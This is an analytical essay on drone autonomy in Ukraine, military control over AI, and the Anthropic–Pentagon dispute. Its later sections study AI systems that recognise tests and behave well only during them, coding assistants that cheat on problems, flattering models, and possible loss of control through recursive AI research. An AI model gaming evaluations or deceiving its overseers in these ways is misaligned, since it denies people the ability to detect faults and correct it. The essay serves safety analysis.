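StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) describes the fourth stage, in which the software finds targets and the operator confirms which are real. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, Martyshchenko reports a comment praising the AI for marking a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not even see. Confirmation can be a weak check in such cases, because a pilot who can't see the target is relying mostly on the software's identification of it.

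The stages also differ in how long the operator is unable to recall the drone. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that locks on at the edge of a 300-metre jamming circle flies unsupervised for about 11 seconds, and one that locks on from a kilometre away does so for 36 seconds. A drone that searches for its own target may be out of contact for its whole flight, and no person has seen what it will attack.

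### What the hit rates show

Most published hit rates come from people who fly or sell the drones. In 2024 a Ukrainian official gave Reuters the estimates that The Christian Science Monitor later repeated. Euromaidan Press (2025) summarises a Forbes report on early tests of AI guidance.

| Source | Flown by hand | With software guidance | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% hit | 70–80% hit | Interviews with units and manufacturers, mostly about 2024 |
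| Official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor | 30–50% hit, as few as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | The figure for guidance was a prediction |
| Euromaidan Press | Jamming stops at least half | 80% hit | Developers' claim, while a unit commander reported mixed results |
| Watling and Reynolds of RUSI | 20–40% reach the target | No separate figure | Varies with the sector and the pilot |

The figures may not all measure the same thing. If 60 percent of drones get close enough to lock on and 80 percent of those hit, a manufacturer can truthfully advertise an 80 percent hit rate, although only 48 percent of the drones the army launched hit their targets. Testers of the Sparrow missile similarly raised its hit rate by discarding failed shots.

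Guidance also makes up for lack of skill. CSIS found that experienced pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so they have less to gain from it. Soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day, which matters to an army short of people. Some of the improvement would therefore remain even if Russia stopped jamming.

The modules seem worth buying even on cautious assumptions. On a $500 drone that hits 30 percent of the time, a $100 module lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate above 36 percent.

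Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. He says guidance has largely solved the jamming problem, and that the fixed-wing drones began relentless attacks on Russian supply convoys that spring. His account shows that use has spread but not by how much, and good public figures for 2026 are hard to find. Russia has followed the same path. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russian developers announced serial production in May 2025 of the Tyuvik, a light drone that homes in on a target its operator has picked.

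### The price of keeping a recall

An army could program its drones to break off whenever they lose contact. Suppose jamming cuts the link on a share j of flights, and the software would hit with probability g if it carried on alone. Breaking off then costs

$$j \times g$$

hits per flight. If jamming cuts half the links and g is 0.7, the army loses 35 hits in every 100 flights. If jamming cuts one link in 20, it loses 3.5.

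The enemy controls the jamming, so an army that builds in this recall gives its opponent a way to switch its drones off. Against an enemy without jammers, keeping the recall has almost no drawback. Militaries are therefore likely to want control least in a war against a capable opponent, which is when supporters of the military case for safety expect them to want reliability most.

How much control an army gives up depends on the stage of autonomy. With an image lock, the army can no longer call off the strike, but a person has just looked at the target and little can change in 11 seconds, although a bus might still pull up beside the truck. With onboard selection, the army also gives up having a person look at the target before the strike.

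### Ways to keep the link

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it, which carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Radio jammers can't affect it, and the pilot can change course or abandon the attack until the last moment. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's use fibre. The counting method is unclear, but if the figures are even roughly right, many drones on both sides avoid jamming without giving up human control.

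Robotics Press' *Conflict Assessment* (2026) notes that the cable limits range because its weight and drag grow with its length. Suppose a drone can lift three kilograms, and each ten kilometres of cable weighs one kilogram with its spool. A 20-kilometre cable then leaves one kilogram for the warhead. Cable can also snag or break, and each attack uses up a new spool. A cable is hardly practical for a drone that attacks convoys 150 kilometres behind the front.

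Frequency hopping changes the radio channel many times a second, in a pattern shared only by the drone and its controller. A jammer that can't follow has to spread its power across all the channels. Relay aircraft help by bringing a friendly transmitter closer to the drone. Both methods have trouble near the target, because the strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance from its transmitter.

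A drone 200 metres from a jammer and 10 kilometres from its pilot receives the jammer's signal 2,500 times more strongly than the pilot's if both transmit at equal power. Hopping across 50 channels cuts the jammer's advantage to a factor of 50. A relay one kilometre from the drone would cut it to a factor of 25 without hopping. Using both makes the friendly signal twice as strong as the jamming, but a jammer with ten times the power would overpower it again.

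So the relay has to fly close to a defended target, where the enemy can shoot it down, and it needs its own battery, radio and crew. CSIS found that relays only partly solve the problem and are not always available. A frequency-hopping radio adds cost and weight to a drone that may fly once. A $100 guidance module is a tempting alternative, and an army may choose it without wanting to remove people from the decision.

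### Drones that picked their own targets

In two publicly known cases, drones reportedly selected and killed people. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center, described the earlier one, a 2024 trial. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found a couple of dead Russian soldiers.

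AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes the drones' manufacturer as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones had no communications link and sent no video, so he inferred what had happened from the bodies. The account rests on his word alone, and nobody knows whether the drones did better or worse than pilots would have. His company has not repeated the trial, perhaps because automatic targeting misses so many camouflaged targets.

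The second case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of The New York Times's investigation, Ukrainian investigators found no antenna in drones of this type, only a camera and an Nvidia minicomputer worth a few hundred dollars. About six drones had flown together without transmitting. The investigators believe that an operator programmed in a place, such as a petrol station, and that the drone then chose the object to hit, such as a propane tank.

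All of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Reporters saw the computers in two similar drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. It doesn't prove that the drone selected its target, because a drone can also reach a fixed point by comparing the ground with stored pictures. The evidence that it selected its target is the code, which Ukrainian experts say lists the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

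The drone doesn't seem to have been very accurate either. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it was heading for the petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and its wreckage killed the three people. Its makers also hadn't encrypted the computer, so anyone who recovered it could study the model for weaknesses.

Ukraine says Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says Ukraine is also testing AI that selects targets in Russian-held Crimea, with no deaths reported by late August. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) says the Bumblebee drone, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can work with or without a pilot. Such a drone may look the same in both modes, so an inspector could not easily tell how much its owner lets the software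 decide.

### Seconds to decide

Speed can push weapons toward autonomy even when no one is jamming the link. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds in the signal between drone and pilot. A vehicle travelling at 80 kilometres an hour moves 44 to 67 metres in that time, so a pilot who aims at the picture on the screen will miss. Software on board the drone tracks the vehicle without that delay. The pilot can still choose the target and hand over only the steering.

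Mass attacks leave defenders little time to decide what to fire at, as ballistic missiles did for Patriot crews. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that more than a dozen AI-driven gun turrets near Kyiv fire clouds of shrapnel at Russian jet drones on their final approach. A drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour would cross the last kilometre in about seven seconds. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step.

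The time that person has depends on the attackers' speed and on how many people share the work. Suppose 64 drones cross a 10-kilometre defended zone together, and an operator needs five seconds to approve each interception. At 180 kilometres an hour, the drones take 200 seconds to cross, and two operators can approve all 64 interceptions. At 500 kilometres an hour, they take 72 seconds, and the work requires five operators. Extra staff can therefore partly make up for faster attacks, but they cannot restore a jammed link.

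Five seconds is barely enough to notice that a track looks odd, though. A commander would do better to decide beforehand that no friendly or civilian aircraft may enter the zone, and then let the interceptors work. If no such aircraft are there, a mistaken interception wastes only a cheap drone. The crews that shot down friendly jets over Iraq and the Red Sea could not be sure that the airspace was clear of friendly aircraft.

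### Does one side's autonomy force the other's?

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. The argument is that jamming leads the attacker to put guidance on its drones, which makes local jammers ineffective against them. The defender then has to shoot the drones down, which takes automated weapons when many arrive at once. The attacker responds with waves too large and fast for human pilots to control, and the cycle continues. Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law told LB.ua that this development can no longer be stopped, though his company has a commercial interest in it because it sells the guidance modules.

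The argument is strong for defence, because a faster enemy leaves a crew less time to respond, but weaker for attacks on ground targets. Whether a Ukrainian strike drone needs to select its own target depends on Russian jamming and on distance, not on whether Russian drones select theirs. A 300-metre jamming circle does not stop a pilot who can lock on from a kilometre away. Onboard selection becomes attractive when the link fails before anyone can see the target, as may happen under wide-area jamming or far behind the front.

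Long range doesn't always require autonomous targeting either. Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) describes backup navigation that compares the terrain below with stored data when the link fails. This can guide a drone to a fixed target such as a refinery, which a person can choose days earlier, but moving convoys are harder.

In June 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that people still flew Ukraine's drones by hand up to the final approach, and that full autonomy was hardly desirable militarily. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and make the key decisions themselves. But the tests in Crimea suggest that Ukraine wants the option of full autonomy.

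The United States is preparing to fight with far more drones. Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that the new headquarters would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Its planners intend to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to discuss its powers with Congress before the end of December. According to Vincent, their memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

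The command is good evidence that the Pentagon wants large numbers of uncrewed weapons soon, but weaker evidence about who will choose the targets, because its approved mission refers to "unmanned capabilities", which include remotely piloted drones. Large numbers still create pressure for autonomy. If every drone needs its own pilot, flying 10,000 at once takes 10,000 pilots, so a force built to win by quantity will want each person to supervise many drones.

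### Limits set before launch

An army can keep some control without a live link by deciding in advance what a drone may attack, where, and for how long. The US directive already calls for limits on time and area. Supporters of this approach can fairly say that commanders have never been able to recall an artillery shell and instead control it by choosing where and when to fire.

An area limit works by changing what the drone can encounter. Suppose an area contains four military trucks and 20 civilian vans, and the software attacks 90 percent of the trucks and 10 percent of the vans. On average, it will attack 3.6 trucks and two vans, so more than a third of its attacks will be wrong. If the area contained the same four trucks but only one van, fewer than 3 percent would be wrong.

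A time limit on the search helps keep the commander's last view of the area current. If a civilian vehicle enters the area every two hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 8 percent during a ten-minute search and 39 percent during an hour-long one.

Some of these limits are more dependable than others. A timer is easy to test. A boundary works only if the drone can determine its position, which jamming or false satellite signals can prevent, so the drone also needs navigation that withstands both. A limit on target type depends on the same neural network whose mistakes it is supposed to contain. According to CSIS, one Ukrainian system recognises infantry, civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. An army can reduce the risk by permitting only targets that look unlike anything civilian, but then its drones can't attack supply vans.

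Even good advance limits do not meet the White House's definition of controllability. If refugees enter the area after launch, nobody can send the drone new instructions. Advance limits therefore work best where such surprises are rare, such as in a minefield between two armies or on a stretch of open sea.

Commanders can also set these limits to suit whatever they want to attack. The 2024 trial had a boundary but no restriction on targets within it, so a surrendering soldier would have been as much a target as a tank. If the Ukrainian investigators are right about Zaporizhzhia, the Russian operators did limit the attack to a place and a type of object, but the place they chose was a petrol station in a city.

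## Whether military control covers loss of control over AI

When a drone loses its radio link, its crew can't control it for seconds or minutes, until it crashes, explodes or runs out of power. Loss of control over AI would last longer, because a capable enough system could stop people from switching it off. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider loss of control the only new danger of the three they list. The other two, being overtaken by a rival and starting a war, are familiar from earlier arms races.

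Armed forces' demand for dependable weapons may not reduce the risk of losing control over AI. A force may insist on drones that hit the right truck and return when recalled, yet never pay for the work that would keep a far more capable system under human control.

### What military demand contributes

A commander can't use a system that doesn't follow instructions, whether the cause is a coding fault or an objective of the system's own. Some of the research that armed forces need is therefore also AI safety research. The White House tells agencies in NSPM-11 to prioritize work on steerability and controllability. If that work produced a way to detect when a planning model had stopped pursuing its commander's objective, a civilian laboratory could use it too.

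The memorandum also orders a plan for high-security computing centres and an AI test range, if Congress pays for them. Such centres would make models harder to steal. Miles Brundage warned in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the leading companies were far from able to stop skilled state attackers, who might then use a stolen model more recklessly than its makers. The same security measures would make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers. The memorandum also tells agencies to help willing companies with staff vetting, data centre security and joint exercises in which people attack the AI.

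Nuclear-armed states are the most encouraging example. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would let AI make the most important decision of his or her life, and that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese armed forces found none about nuclear decisions. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would refuse to hand over the decision. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and think automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground.

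Human control of nuclear launch also gives up little military advantage, so it is limited evidence that militaries would keep control where they had more to lose by it. Nuclear weapons mostly have large targets that planners chose long ago, so AI adds little to the decision. Human control is a bigger disadvantage for drones, because jamming can cut them off from their operators, and both sides in Ukraine have reportedly tried weapons that pick their own targets in those conditions.

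### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic fought publicly over who controls a military AI system. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives this history, which neither side disputes.

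Anthropic's position on weapons rested mainly on reliability. In a February statement, it accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said current models were not reliable enough to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. It said the Pentagon had not accepted its offer to work together on improving reliability. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. It also said that giving up its limits on weapons and surveillance would go against its founding purpose.

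Hegseth held that the armed forces must be able to use the model for every lawful purpose, and that elected leaders decide how they fight. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who also oversees reliability thresholds for autonomous weapons, gave a more military reason, writing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later said the company had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for any exception to its limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

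The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but in his view a company can't become part of military systems and also keep a private veto over lawful operations.

Horowitz thought the dispute was unnecessary. He told Schneider that Anthropic was probably right about the limits of language models, but he criticized its phrase "fully autonomous weapons" as vague. As far as he knew, the Pentagon was not asking for weapons that ran on Claude, so the two sides were arguing about a request the Pentagon might make in the future. He added that a model available only through the cloud can't guide a weapon that has no data link.

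On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for sources an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

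The courts have so far disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and the designation under one law. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a second law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

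Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear it. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its work.

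### Control over a system and control against its vendor

Anthropic worried that a weapon would kill the wrong people, while the Pentagon worried that a model would stop when soldiers needed it. These worries correspond to the "never" and the "always" in the dilemma that Feaver described for nuclear weapons.

They also used "control" in two senses. In the first, an armed force controls a system if its own people can see what the system does and correct it. In the second, the force controls a system if the company that made it can't restrict, alter or disable it. A force can have one kind of control without the other. For example, a crew might own a drone outright but be unable to recall it, or have a recall command that always works on a drone that its maker can ground.

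Lin found that Anthropic had no technical way to reach Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the appeals court majority as accepting a reasonable fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design". The two findings about the technology are compatible, because a company that can't reach a deployed model still decides how to train the next one.

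Neither court had to decide whether people can control such models at all. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The concession helped Anthropic's case, but any danger that comes from not understanding these models also applies to Claude's replacements.

In June, the White House addressed the vendor question in NSPM-11. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year. Nguyen reads the memorandum as banning "kill switches". He thinks it settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what the system may lawfully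 do.

The clause makes military sense, because soldiers can't plan around a tool that a company might withdraw, and an enemy who broke into the company's network could shut the system down. But a second party able to stop the system can also catch failures that the military misses. Suppose the military's operators notice 60 percent of dangerous failures in time, and the company's engineers independently notice 60 percent. If either can stop the system, together they catch 84 percent. If each also stops 1 percent of missions by mistake, the force loses about 2 percent of its missions instead of 1. A force at war might reject that trade-off for a missile defence system but accept it for a model that could do harm on a much larger scale.

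The military version of Claude had no such second check, since Anthropic could neither shut it down nor see what users asked it. This left all the monitoring to the government, which had cut its operational test office. The memorandum's definition of incident response covers degraded performance and lost data, and its examples are malfunctions and enemy attacks, neither of which describes a model that effectively pursues the wrong objective.

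### Before there is a weapon

An army buys a model after a developer has built it, and people could lose control of it before the purchase. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. If one of these systems began to work against its developers, it would do so inside a company's data centre, possibly months before the military saw a demonstration. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for getting new models starts at public release, so its own tests would come too late.

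Developers have their own safety staff and tests, but they also compete with each other. Brundage found that by 2025 outside testing of a new model typically lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change but doubts that they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated that the company might relax its safeguards if others did.

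A government could in principle use its buying power to demand evidence about how a developer supervises its most capable unreleased models. Anthropic says the supply chain designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth. In this dispute, the US government used that leverage to remove restrictions on use.

Military money may also go to the easier part of the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish technical problems with clear criteria for success from "wicked" ones, where each solution creates new difficulties. Their first group includes research on making current AI follow instructions, and their second includes steering a population of rapidly changing AI systems and searching for dangers nobody has thought of. A procurement officer can write a contract for the first kind of work and check whether the supplier has delivered,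 but it's hard to see what a contract for the second would specify.

### Systems that behave well during tests

An armed force that needs reliable AI will get a fault corrected if it can see the fault, is harmed by it and finds it in time. A deceptive system hides what it would do if nobody were checking, so the fault is hard to see and hard to find in time.

The usual statistics for testing a system are valid only if it behaves the same way in tests and in use. Suppose a model would abuse one opportunity in 20 when it believed nobody was watching. If it couldn't tell a test from real work, testers would have a 95 percent chance of catching it within 59 trials, and its chance of passing 300 in a row would be about one in five million. Now suppose it recognises 98 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in only one test in 1,000, so it has a 74 percent chance of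 passing all 300, and testers need about 3,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of catching it. After 300 clean trials, they would normally conclude with 95 percent confidence that the model fails less than once in 100 tasks, although its true failure rate in use would be five in 100.

A hostile army that saves its best jamming for the war creates a similar problem, but testers can keep that army off the test range, whereas the model they are testing is itself the opponent. Using trials the model can't recognise helps more than running more trials. If it recognised only half of them, it would misbehave in one test in 40, and 119 trials would give a 95 percent chance of catching it. Armed forces have some experience with this from hunting spies, who also behave well when they think someone is watching. They could plant false opportunities for misbehaviour in the model's ordinary work and keep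 the monitoring secret from it. That requires realistic settings and patient staff, which are hard to provide under the Pentagon's deadlines.

Models already show mild forms of this behaviour. Brundage reports that AI systems sometimes give programmers answers meant to pass as solutions without solving the problem. More generally, he says that developers can build ever-smarter systems but do not yet know how to understand or control them reliably.

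### Does misbehaviour already make a model unusable?

A company that sells AI agents has little use for one that lies about its work or does things nobody asked for, and an army has even less. If buyers refused such agents, developers would lose sales by releasing them, and making an agent useful would also require making it safe.

Suppose a developer shelved a new model because it deceived people in tests. This wouldn't show that customers would have rejected the model, since the developer might have been as worried about its reputation or the public as about sales. A government that believed a rival was about to overtake it might not wait for a better version. The developer could also keep running the model after deciding not to sell it, which matters if the danger begins in the laboratory.

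Buyers have put up with some misbehaviour. Brundage mentions widely used coding assistants, including Anthropic's Claude Code, that cheated on problems. He also mentions a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and then withdrew because it flattered users too much. Suppose the buyer gains 1 from each honest answer and loses 4 from each deceptive one. The model is then worth using until one answer in five is deceptive. If the loss is 999, as it might be in planning a strike, the limit is one in 1,000. So a careful force should demand a far more honest model for targeting than for paperwork. Hegseth was willing to accept "imperfect alignment" without distinguishing between such uses.

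The calculation also assumes that the buyer knows how often the model deceives. Crude deception puts customers off because they notice it. If developers respond by training away the deception that testers catch, the model may become honest or just better at avoiding detection, and sales would be the same either way.

### No second trial, and losses that everyone shares

The US Navy was able to spend 21 months repairing the Mark 14 torpedo because it could survive hundreds of failures. If a very capable AI system escaped human control altogether, its makers might never get to apply what they had learned.

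Smaller failures could come first, though, and the coding assistants that cheated may be an example. In 2025 Brundage thought the best argument that a given system was safe was that it wasn't smart enough to do much harm, and he expected that argument to stop holding soon. While it holds, people can learn from deceptive models without much harm. What they learn will stay useful only if more capable systems fail in similar ways, and a system that is better at hiding its faults might not.

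A state that neglects safety also puts other states at risk. Suppose there are ten equal states, and one of them could pause its most advanced project. It would lose 20 units by pausing, but the chance of a disaster in which each state loses 1,000 units would fall by one percentage point. The pause would therefore save each state 10 units on average. That is less than the 20 units the state would lose, so it continues the project, even though the pause would save the ten states 100 units in total.

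The argument weakens as the disaster gets worse. If each state stood to lose 10,000 units, it would gain 100 from pausing and would pause out of self-interest. The decision then depends on how much its leaders think a pause would lower the risk. If they think it would do so by only a tenth of a percentage point, the gain falls back to 10 and they carry on. Generals have seen torpedoes fail, but nobody has seen this kind of disaster, so leaders could easily underestimate this reduction.

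Other states might apply the missing pressure to prevent loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten sabotage against any project that aims at dominance through AI, since one state's loss of control would endanger them all. They liken this to nuclear deterrence. However, rivals would fear the project just as much if its owner kept control of a decisive weapon. A state therefore can't escape the threat by making its AI safer, so the threat gives it no extra reason to try. Rivals also have to know that the project exists, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles.

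### Obedience to a reckless order

A military AI that never deceived its commanders and always stopped when told would still carry out a reckless order as faithfully as a wise one. A soldier can hesitate over an order, ask for it in writing or refuse it, and a fully obedient system would remove that check. Since nobody wants a disobedient system either, protection against reckless orders has to come from the people and institutions that give them.

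AI Frontiers considers human decisions the greater nuclear danger because AI can shorten the time leaders have to make them. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to judge whether an attack is real and how to respond. New missiles that use AI to manoeuvre around defences can cut this to less than ten. This makes war more likely even if a human makes the decision, because a leader with six minutes and a firm recommendation on the screen is under pressure to act on the first idea proposed.

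A model's obedience could even lead to loss of control. A government that feared falling behind might order its obedient model to design a more capable successor in half the time and to skip the checks that slowed the work. The model would comply, and without those checks the successor might not obey the government.
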